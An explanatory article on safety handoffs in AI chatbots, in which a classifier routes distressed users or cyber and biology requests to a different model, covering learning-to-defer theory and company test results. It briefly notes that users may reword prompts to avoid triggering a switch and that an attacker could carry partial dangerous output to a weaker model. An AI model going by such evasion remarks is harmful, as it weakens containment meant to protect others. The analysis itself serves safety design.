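# Handing risky conversations from one AI model to a more cautious one

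## What it means to hand a conversation to another model

Companies that run AI chatbots usually have several language models, and a handoff is a switch from one model to another during a conversation. Products switch models for reasons such as speed and price, and some also do it for safety. In those products, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) reads each conversation, and a more cautious model answers when the classifier detects risk. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began testing such a system in September 2025 for users who seemed to be in distress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched one in June 2026 for requests that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

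The model that works best for most conversations may handle a few of them badly. A fast chat model can be good at recipes and emails and still respond badly to someone who is thinking about suicide. A company's most capable model is the best choice for a hard programming job, but that capability also makes it the one an attacker would most like to use. Moving everyone to a more cautious model would make the product worse for many people, so the company switches models only where it detects risk.

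### The path of one message

When a user sends a message to such a product, the detector, a classifier that looks for risk, scores the conversation. The system compares that score with a threshold the company set in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the receiving model answers. Otherwise the primary model answers, as it does in the great majority of conversations.

The detector may read more than the words the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude's checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. A web page that Claude fetched can therefore trigger a handoff even if the user's question was harmless. Claude then reruns the request on the receiving model in the same conversation and shows a notice of the switch. The receiving model has its own safety checks and may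 also block the request.

The primary model also has safeguards besides the detector. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes several layers of them in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one for stolen passwords, on its own. Classifiers then handle the remaining ambiguous requests, and if they signal high risk, the entire request goes to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills.

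### Four possible outcomes

A conversation is either risky or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not. That gives four cases.

| | The conversation is risky | The conversation is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the threshold: the receiving model answers** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Score at or below the threshold: the primary model answers** | Miss | Correct pass |

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct passes into false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this trade-off using two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are risky (hits divided by hits plus false alarms). Recall is the share of risky conversations that the detector flags (hits divided by hits plus misses). OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall.

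The table's two columns are also very unequal in size. The base rate, the share of all conversations or messages that are risky, is tiny for the kinds of distress OpenAI has measured. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so few risky messages, even a very accurate detector may produce more false alarms than hits, just as an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

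The table describes only the detector. A hit can still end badly if the receiving model answers poorly, and a miss can end well because the primary model has had safety training too. In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time, against 91% for an updated version. Handing these conversations from the older version to the newer would have improved the result in roughly 14 of every 100. On difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the figures were 27% and 92%, a gain of about 65 in 100. The gaps would be smaller in ordinary traffic, because the test conversations were chosen to provoke failures.

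### Care and containment

Handoffs serve two purposes. One is to care for a person in distress by moving them to a model that reasons for longer or follows safety rules more closely. The other is to contain dangerous know-how by sending requests for it to a model that is less able to supply it.

OpenAI argued for the first kind on the grounds that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, would behave better in delicate situations. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, these models applied safety guidelines more consistently and held up better against users who tried to trick them. Caution here means responding well to the user. The receiving model has to notice a veiled hint of self-harm, avoid endorsing a delusion and know when to suggest outside help. These tasks probably require more ability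 rather than less.

Containment instead relies on the receiving model being less capable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the receiving model in Anthropic's first system, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that reach it. That is somewhat stronger than Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the cybersecurity safeguards aim to block access to the abilities of its most powerful class of models, which leaves the user with whatever Opus 4.8 can do within its own safeguards. On either account, the receiving model may be willing to help, and it is "more cautious" mainly because its help is less useful to an attacker.

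A good receiving model for one purpose can therefore be a bad one for the other. OpenAI named GPT-5-thinking as an example of a model for distressed users. It had already decided, as a precaution, to treat that model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Sending suspicious biology questions to it would have defeated the purpose of containment. There is also little reason to think that a person in crisis would be better off with a model chosen for being less capable.

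The two kinds of handoff also differ in whom they protect. When a user is in distress, the company switches models for that user's benefit, though the user may dislike it. In containment, the company is protecting other people from the user, so a legitimate virologist who gets a weaker answer is worse off and gains no protection.

### The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic deployed

ChatGPT could already switch models before OpenAI used this ability to handle distress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based partly on the type and difficulty of the conversation. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September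 that testing had begun, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The system chose a model for each message, and the switch was temporary. Its scope had apparently grown by then, as the news site The Decoder noted that Turley spoke of "sensitive or emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company began sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had just retrained for them, when users had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting.

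Anthropic introduced its system with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of vetted organisations. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 generally. At launch, as Anthropic described it, classifiers flagged requests in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and the user was told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

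The company has since extended the arrangement to later models and changed some of the receiving models. The table below lists the main handoffs in Claude's own apps.

| Primary model | Flagged for cybersecurity | Flagged for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No handoff |

Opus 5 appears in the table as both a primary and a receiving model. Anthropic considers it less able than Fable 5 to carry out long research projects in biology, so it answers biology questions itself and also takes those that Fable 5 hands over. It also receives a narrow set of requests about building advanced language models from Opus 5.5. In cybersecurity, Anthropic has judged Opus 5 capable enough that it needs to hand some conversations to another model. Whether a model is a receiving model depends on the subject and on the other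 models available.

Anthropic still uses handoffs as of December 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's newest general model, states that many flagged biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models. Businesses that use Claude through the API must set up the handoff themselves.

OpenAI's distress routing, by contrast, seems to be gone. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that it ended for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan when OpenAI removed the router from those plans. It is less clear what happened for other subscribers, but OpenAI retired the GPT-5 models that had received these conversations in February 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October 2026 list no replacement. It is also unclear whether the cybersecurity rerouting in Codex is still running. For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI described a different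 procedure in which an extra safety check delays the answer and the user may choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. The only clearly documented handoffs still running at the two companies are therefore for containment, although OpenAI's first safety routing in ChatGPT was for distress.

### What a company can do instead

The most obvious alternative to a handoff is a refusal. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". This is hard to dispute for false alarms, since a student with a harmless toxicology question gets an answer. The comparison is less favourable when the flagged request is harmful, because the weaker model may give an attacker some help that a refusal would not. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity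 checks*, suspicious cybersecurity activity in the company's programming interface can lead to an error message or a temporary loss of access, with no second model involved.

A model can give a partial answer instead of refusing or fully complying. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to give what it calls safe completions, which help as far as safety rules allow. For instance, the model might explain a biological process in general terms but leave out the laboratory detail. This suits questions that have both good and bad uses, and it doesn't require switching models. But the model still has the dangerous ability, so a user who gets around its training may get everything. Handing the conversation to a weaker model limits what such a user can get.

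The lightest response to a user in distress is a crisis notice, a message that gives a helpline number or suggests other support. A false alarm irritates the user only for a moment. The notice doesn't improve the conversation that follows, but companies can easily combine it with a handoff. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's access to crisis hotlines while it was also rerouting sensitive conversations.

A more serious alternative to a handoff is to keep the same model and give it stricter instructions or better information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm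 cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others, though these figures don't show how many answers still fell short. The method also avoids much of the disruption that a handoff causes even when the receiving model answers just as well, such as delay and broken continuity. It looks less promising for containment, because better information doesn't make a model less capable, and OpenAI has so far said only that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

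Finally, the company can involve a person. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes alerts that the company sends to parents when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* an optional feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if the user talks about suicide in a way that raises serious concern. A parent or friend can check on the user in person, which a model cannot do. But an alert discloses something very private and takes time to review, so OpenAI reserves it for rare cases. In containment, human judgement usually comes earlier, through programmes that vet security professionals and biologists and loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

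## When a handoff is worth making

The theory behind handoffs began with programs that may decline to answer. In 1970, Chow studied pattern-recognition programs that sort cases into categories and can reject the uncertain ones. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection. The program should then answer only when it is at least 90% confident, because below that level the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for rejecting. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the general rule that the program should answer only when its confidence is at least one minus the rejection penalty.

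Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whether the case goes to a leading specialist or an exhausted trainee. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) dropped this assumption and named the resulting problem "learning to defer". In one of its examples, a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, can pass a patient to a doctor. The program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it should pass those patients on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

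Madras and colleagues wrote this down as a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Let s be 1 if the program passes a case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. With losses written as positive numbers, the deferral loss is the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × (the program's loss) + s × (the other decision-maker's loss + γ)

Each case adds to the total the loss of whoever decided it, plus a fixed penalty γ if the program passed it on. To keep the total low, the program has to predict which of the two decision-makers will do better on each case. Chow's problem is the special case where the other decision-maker's loss is always the same, so that loss and γ combine into a single constant penalty for passing a case on.

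### A threshold for conversations

In a chat product, the primary model takes the program's place and the receiving model takes the doctor's. Four quantities then decide whether a handoff pays:

- p is the probability that the conversation is risky.
- a is the harm that the handoff averts if the conversation is risky.
- b is the loss from handing off a harmless conversation, for instance because the receiving model's answer is less useful.
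- c is the switching cost, such as delay and broken continuity, which arises in both cases.

The expected gain from a handoff is p × a − (1 − p) × b − c. The handoff is worth making when this is above zero, and rearranging gives the rule:

**Hand off when p > (b + c) / (a + b).**

Only the ratios between a, b and c matter, so any unit will do. Let one unit be the annoyance of a slightly worse answer to a harmless question, which makes b = 1, and suppose that switching is about as annoying, so c = 1. If a handoff prevents 200 units of harm in a risky conversation, the threshold is 2/201, or about 1%. The company should then hand off even conversations that are 98% likely to be harmless. If a handoff prevents only 20 units, the threshold rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. If it prevents 1 unit, the threshold is 100% and the company should never hand off, because even when the conversation is certain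 to be risky, the harm prevented would only equal the annoyance of switching.

Mistakes close to the threshold do little harm. With a = 200, it hardly matters which model answers when the probability of risk is 1%, but a company that keeps a conversation with a 50% probability of risk loses an expected 98.5 units. Handing off a certainly harmless conversation wastes 2 units. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that, in general, the expected loss from a wrong decision equals the expected difference between the two options. Finding out whether a is 20 or 200 is therefore probably more useful than fine-tuning the threshold for a guessed value.

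The loss b can also be negative. A reasoning model might answer harmless questions better than a fast chat model, though more slowly. If that advantage outweighs the switching cost, b + c is below zero and so is the threshold. The company should then give everyone the receiving model. Handing off for distress makes sense only if the receiving model is worse in some way for ordinary conversations, even if only slower or more expensive.

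The formula also works only if p is a true probability, meaning that about one in a hundred of the conversations the detector rates at 1% should be risky. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A company that handles both distress and dangerous know-how has another reason to use separate thresholds, because a, b and c differ between the two.

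Some companies may find it easier to cap the share of conversations they hand off than to quantify harm relative to the drawbacks of a handoff. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent under mild conditions, because each cap corresponds to some penalty per handoff. A company that sets a cap therefore also sets a penalty, whether or not it has calculated it.

### Risk is not the same as benefit

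The harm averted, a, is the harm done if the primary model continues minus the harm if the receiving model takes over. Even an extremely dangerous conversation can have a small a if both models would handle it equally well or badly. A detector trained on examples labelled "risky" and "harmless" therefore detects only whether a conversation is risky, not whether the receiving model would handle it better.

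In OpenAI's tests, the gain from the newer model was about 14 in 100 for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 65 in 100 for those about psychosis or mania. Suppose that a bad answer does 300 units of harm in either kind of conversation, and that b and c are still 1. Then a is 42 for the first kind and 195 for the second, and the thresholds are about 4.7% and 1%. The company should therefore hand off the second kind at less than a quarter of the risk needed to hand off the first, even though a bad answer does the same harm in both.

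A detector may give its highest scores to conversations where a handoff adds little. When a user states a plan to end their life, almost any recent model will probably recognise the crisis. Models are more likely to differ on a veiled hint, which the detector also scores lower. Containment, where the handoff goes to a weaker model, has a similar problem. If a biology question has an answer in any textbook, the weaker model will give much the same answer, so the handoff prevents almost no harm, however alarming the topic.

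Madras and colleagues also concluded that if the doctor is biased against some group of patients, the program should pass on fewer patients from that group. A similar problem would arise in handoffs if the receiving model handled distressed users well in English but poorly in another language. A single threshold for both languages would then send some people to a model that serves them worse.

### Training a system to decide

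A company could set a, b and c by hand, or it could try to learn the whole decision from examples. Training a neural network to minimise the deferral loss doesn't work, however. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Passing a case on is a yes-or-no decision, and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips it. The loss is therefore flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps, so training has no direction to follow.

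Learning when to defer can be hard for any efficient training method. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case in which the classifier and the deferral rule each divide the data with a flat boundary, and some pair of boundaries makes no mistakes. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does even slightly better than coin-tossing, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

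Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. If the task has ten categories, the network spreads its probability over eleven options. Let q(correct) be the share it gives to the right category and q(defer) the share it gives to deferring. The loss on one training example is

−log q(correct) − log q(defer) if the expert got the example right, and
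−log q(correct) if the expert got it wrong.

Training always rewards the right category, and it rewards deferring only where the expert would have been right. After ideal training, the share the network gives to each category, and to deferring, is proportional to that option's chance of being right. If the best category has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has a 90% chance, the shares are 0.7/1.9 (about 0.37) and 0.9/1.9 (about 0.47), so the system correctly defers.

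Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also minimises the true deferral loss. This was the first such result for learning to defer with many categories. But the proof assumes that the network can represent any function, and real networks can't.

That gap mattered on a simple data set that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues constructed. A perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule existed for it, but all the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good one. When the expert is right, their own surrogate loss takes the logarithm of the sum of q(correct) and q(defer). The network then gets full credit for choosing either option, whereas the older loss penalised it for not choosing both. Minimising the new loss finds a perfect pair whenever the class of models contains one, a property called realizable consistency. The team couldn't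 establish whether the loss was also consistent in the original sense.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it was. They also found losses that keep both guarantees for any bounded cost, whereas most of the earlier losses they reviewed covered only whether an answer was right or wrong. This second result is more useful for handoffs, because a missed crisis does much more harm than a slightly dull recipe, even if both count as wrong answers.

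A consistent method can still learn poorly from limited data. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, cite recent findings that consistent losses can underfit, and show that one common kind makes poor use of incomplete records. These theorems also don't establish how heavily a company should penalize a missed crisis, and a system trained with the wrong penalties will learn the wrong rule, however good its surrogate loss.

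### Models that already exist, and several receiving models

Much of this work trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialize in the cases it will keep. AI companies usually start with finished models and need to learn only which one should answer, which researchers call the two-stage case. The loss is simpler here, since each conversation adds only the penalty for the model the system picked. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed surrogates for this loss that have the same guarantees with two models and, under further assumptions, with more. Earlier two-stage losses were not realizably consistent when the penalties depended on the models' errors, as they do in a handoff.

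When several models could receive the conversation, the best rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each receiving model its own cost, which can combine its errors with a fixed fee. Refusing can also be one of the options. The table shows a made-up example for a biology question, with the switching cost included.

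| Response | Cost if the request is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The primary model answers | 200 | 0 |
| A weaker receiving model answers | 21 | 2 |
| The system refuses | 0 | 10 |

With these numbers, the primary model should answer when the probability of harm is below about 1.1%, and the receiving model should answer when it is between 1.1% and about 28%. Above that, a refusal is best. A company with these three possible responses therefore needs two thresholds. The result gives some support to Anthropic's practice of handing off many flagged requests and blocking others outright. If a refusal annoyed harmless users less, the range in which a handoff is best would shrink, and it would disappear if that annoyance were rated 2 or below.

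In Montreuil and colleagues' setting, the system also chooses what information the receiving party gets. It picks an expert and an extra source together, and pays a fee for each. A source that corrects one expert's mistakes may do little for another, so the system should compare the experts with each one given its most useful source. For a handoff, that might mean choosing between a reasoning model that has notes from earlier conversations and a specialist model that sees only the latest messages.

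Training a system to choose both an expert and whether to give it extra information is easy to get wrong. Montreuil and colleagues describe two experts. The first has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first is clearly better, since the system can leave out the information. But a natural-looking surrogate loss, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, is affected by the 0.90 option even though nobody would use it. It scores the experts at 0.60 and 0.40 and so prefers the second.

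### When the primary model's own confidence is enough

If the primary model's uncertainty could trigger the handoff, the company would not need a separate detector. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this for cascades, in which a cheap model goes first and hands some cases to a more expensive one. Once both models are trained, the best rule is to hand off when the second model's probability of being correct exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using the second model. Many cascades use only the first model's confidence, and this often works surprisingly well.

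Handing off when the first model has low confidence works if those are also the cases where the second model helps most. The clearest example is a second model that is equally reliable on every case, which is equivalent to Chow's constant penalty for passing on a case. Some recent systems make this assumption. *SWE-Router* (2026) describes a method that lets a weaker model begin a programming task, then decides whether to restart it with a stronger one. The tested version treats the stronger model's chance of success as an unknown constant, so the decision depends only on how the weaker model is doing.

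The shortcut can fail when the second model is a specialist. Suppose the primary model has a 60% chance of handling one conversation well and a 40% chance with another, while the receiving model's chances are 95% and 30%. A rule based on the primary model's confidence would hand off the second conversation first, even though this lowers its chance of being handled well from 40% to 30%. Jitkrittum and colleagues also found that the shortcut can fail when labels are so noisy that neither model can do better than chance on some cases, and when the data differ from the training data.

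A receiving model for distressed users is a specialist in this sense. When the primary model is unsure about tax law or the date of a battle, a model chosen for its handling of crises won't necessarily know more. The primary model may also be confident while it endorses a delusion. In containment, high confidence could even be a stronger reason to hand off than low confidence, because the company most wants to replace a model that is sure of its answer to a dangerous question. Low confidence therefore looks like a poor trigger for either kind of safety handoff.

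Measuring a model's confidence can be expensive, too. One method has the small model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that this adds to the cost of every question, including those the system doesn't hand off. With ten answers per question and a handoff rate of 10%, the method is cheaper than using the large model every time only if the large model costs more than 11.1 times as much as the small one.

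Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest running both models on examples with known answers, then training a small extra model to predict from the input how much their performance will differ. This clearly improved on confidence alone where confidence had failed. A chat company could do the same with graded answers to real or simulated conversations, training a model to predict how much a handoff would help. It could use this model alongside a risk detector or in place of one.

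### Conversations unfold over many messages

Nearly all of the theory so far treats each case separately. In a conversation, the decision comes up again with each message, and each answer affects what the user writes next. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, call case-by-case deferral myopic for this reason. Their method compares passing a patient to a clinician now with waiting one more step, allowing for a later handoff. It defers when the probability that waiting is worse, after including a penalty for deferring, exceeds a safety limit, so it often defers before anything has visibly gone wrong.

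Suppose a conversation has a 2% probability of risk, with a = 200 and b = c = 1 as before. Handing off now has an expected gain of about 2 units. If the user's next message will show for certain whether the conversation is risky, waiting for it avoids almost all false alarms, but some of the harm may already have happened by then. Waiting is better only if a later handoff would still avert more than 102 of the 200 units. When a single answer could contain the dangerous instructions, a later handoff would avert little, so containment can rarely wait. When a user's distress is building slowly, waiting may lose much less.

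The threshold also depends on how long the handoff lasts. In a sticky handoff, the receiving model also answers later messages, but the switching cost c is incurred only once. If a and b are the same for each of the next n messages, the threshold becomes (b + c/n) / (a + b). In the example, it falls from 1% for a single message to 0.55% for ten. This holds only if the risk persists. If the risk passes after one message, the user keeps getting the less suitable model for no benefit.

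The evidence on whether to decide early or late is mixed, and most of it comes from research on saving money. In *TACIT-Switch* (2026), Lei and Huang's system starts each task with a cheap model and adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated or invalid actions. It then multiplies the estimated probability that the strong model would succeed at that kind of task by the estimated probability that the trouble is bad enough for a handoff to be useful. If the product is high enough, the strong model takes over for the rest of the task, so tasks that it would probably fail too tend to stay with the cheap model. The system solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 when the handoff came at a fixed step, at similar cost.

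*Handoff Curves* (Matos, Liu and Zhang, 2026) was less encouraging. It recorded 34,204 complete runs of three models on tasks with several steps, and compared choosing a model only at the start with also allowing a later switch. In the main comparison, allowing a switch brought no clear benefit on either of two benchmarks and raised costs on one. *Switchcraft* (2026) offers more support for switching. Choosing a model only at the first message was 19.2% cheaper than choosing again at each message, but 5.74 percentage points less accurate.

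These results may differ because the first message reveals more in some tasks than in others. If a task's difficulty is obvious from the start, watching it unfold adds little. Distress often isn't obvious at first, and *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) notes that risk often emerges over the course of a conversation. It reports that after a safety layer designed for such conversations was added to two existing models, the share of responses that psychologists considered suitably escalated rose from 28.3% to 87.5%. The models themselves stayed the same, so this isn't evidence for handoffs, but it does suggest that deciding only once, at the first message, would miss a good deal of risk.

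Taking over a conversation midway can also make the receiving model perform worse. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks. When a stronger model took over with the full record of the weaker model's work, it closed only 47% of the quality gap between the two in one pair of models and 36% in another. Removing the record but keeping the edited files raised these figures to 64% and 84%, so the weaker model's reasoning had evidently made the stronger model's work worse. If something similar happened in chat, a company that estimated a = 200 from fresh conversations would get 94 or 72, and its threshold should be 2% to 3% instead of 1%.

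The opposite switch, from a stronger model to a weaker one, is more worrying for containment. With the full record, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger model's advantage in one pair and 79% in the other. Removing the record reduced this to 28% and 53%. If an attacker has already obtained half of a dangerous project from the primary model, a less capable receiving model may therefore be able to build on it. These were ordinary programming tasks, so the figures may not carry over to weapons or cyberattacks, but they suggest that a containment handoff prevents less harm the later it comes.

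The switching cost also changes during a conversation. Companies save money by storing a model's processed version of the conversation so far, and a new model can't reuse it. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng et al., 2026) cites prices for one Claude model of $3.00 per million tokens (words or word fragments) of new input and $0.30 per million tokens of stored input. At those prices, reading a 50,000-token conversation costs 15 cents as new input and 1.5 cents from storage. The extra 13.5 cents matters far less than preventing a suicide, but it adds up over millions of false alarms. People may also mind a switch more after confiding in one model for an hour than at the start of a conversation, so the human part of c probably grows too.

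### Losses that nobody knows and models that change

The formula treats a, b and c as known, but b and c are hard to measure, and a is partly a moral judgement. Someone has to decide how many slightly worse answers to accept in order to handle one crisis better. In containment, a may be so large that the formula stops being helpful. If a handoff averted a million units of harm in a harmful request, the threshold would be about two in a million, and no detector can reliably tell that probability from zero. A company that believed a was that large would give the capable model only to people it had vetted, at least for that subject.

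Companies also learn little from their own handoff decisions, because they can't see how the conversation would have gone with the primary model. They can generate the answer it would have given, but they can't know how the user would have replied. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system passes cases to human experts with limited capacity. Feedback arrives late and only for some cases, and the penalty for deferring depends on the current state of the system. That dependence matters a great deal if the final step is a human reviewer, but less if the conversation goes to another model, since a company can run many copies of it.

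The theory also mostly assumes that the decision-makers stay the same, though *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is one sign that researchers have begun to relax this. In practice, AI companies replace their models every few months, and users may change their wording once they notice what triggers a switch. Each new primary or receiving model changes both a and b. When a safety update makes the primary model as good with distressed users as the receiving model, a falls to zero and the handoffs should stop, even if the detector is just as accurate as before.

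## Choosing the model that takes over

The receiving model has to perform better than the primary model on the conversations the detector flags, but not necessarily overall. For users in distress, the most detailed public evidence comes from the safety tests OpenAI has run on its own models since October 2025. For containment, it comes mainly from Anthropic, and some of that evidence counts against the receiving model.

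### OpenAI's tests on conversations about distress

OpenAI tests three areas: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and similar symptoms, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that displaces a user's relationships or obligations. In automated tests, the October update to GPT-5 raised scores by about 14 points on suicide and self-harm and 65 on psychosis. OpenAI reported that the score on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% in the same kind of test.

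Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o. They found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on psychosis and similar problems. But any two clinicians rating the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score such conversations.

The automated tests also put older models at a disadvantage. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the newer tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. Almost any other model will look better on questions chosen because one model failed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the test conversations are typically very long and include bad answers from past models. They therefore imitate a handoff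 fairly well, because the model being tested has to recover from another model's mistakes.

The same document compares fast models with reasoning models, the comparison that matters for OpenAI's original handoff. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed OpenAI's policies. The December scores for GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For GPT-5, OpenAI scored statements of suicidal intent and requests for self-harm instructions separately.

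| Model | Psychosis, mania, delusions | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 25.1 | 68.8 | 89.3 intent, 85.8 instructions |
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.6 | 81.2 | 95.9 intent, 97.9 instructions |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 94.4 | 98.6 | 89.3 intent, 94.3 instructions |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5 | 95.5 | 96.3 |

Differences of a few points may mean little, since OpenAI gives no margins of error and has revised the tests. The August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October document and 68.8% in the November one. Scores in the November and December documents are easier to compare, because the GPT-5.1 models' scores on psychosis and emotional reliance are the same in both.

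Results on hard cases also don't always carry over to ordinary use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, but early measurements with real users showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. A detector with a low threshold will send the receiving model many mild cases, so a company needs results from ordinary use as well as from hard cases.

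### How the reasoning models lost their role

When OpenAI began rerouting distressed users in September 2025, the reasoning model was the better choice on every test in the table. It was still a poor choice for conversations involving delusions, because more than half of its answers in them broke OpenAI's policies.

After OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress, it scored twice as high on delusions as the reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking. Training for the specific problem evidently helped more than reasoning in general. GPT-5-thinking still scored higher on self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for much longer.

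In October, OpenAI then made its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, the receiving model. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5 Instant "performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions. The November scores only partly support this. GPT-5 Instant did better than GPT-5 Thinking on delusions, but it failed 10.7% of the hard cases on suicidal intent, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The October change may have made responses worse for users at risk of suicide.

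In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheapest plan to reasoning models. The release note and the GPT-5.2 safety document were both dated 11 December. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that OpenAI's stated aim was to give users more control over which model they used. By then the safety case for switching users to reasoning models was also weak. Moving a conversation from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.2 Thinking would have prevented two or three failures in every 100 hard conversations about self-harm, but added eight in every 100 about delusions.

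A handoff for self-harm alone might still have been worthwhile. In November, OpenAI had listed "routing to specific safer models" as an option if monitoring after launch showed a need. It has since replaced its fast model more than once, and by May 2026 ChatGPT was using GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI. Each replacement can change which model handles each kind of distress better, so the December scores aren't enough to choose a model today.

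Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested its models in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the user. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own app, five Claude models behaved appropriately throughout in 54% to 69% of conversations, and the margins of error were about as large as the differences between the models. With the instructions, the four models available in the app did so in 90% to 100%. Fable 5.1 rose from 60% to 94%, while its refusals of harmless questions on the subject rose from zero to 0.45%. Because refusals rose so little, a company can use the instructions in every conversation, which leaves much less for a handoff to improve.

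### A different receiving model for each subject

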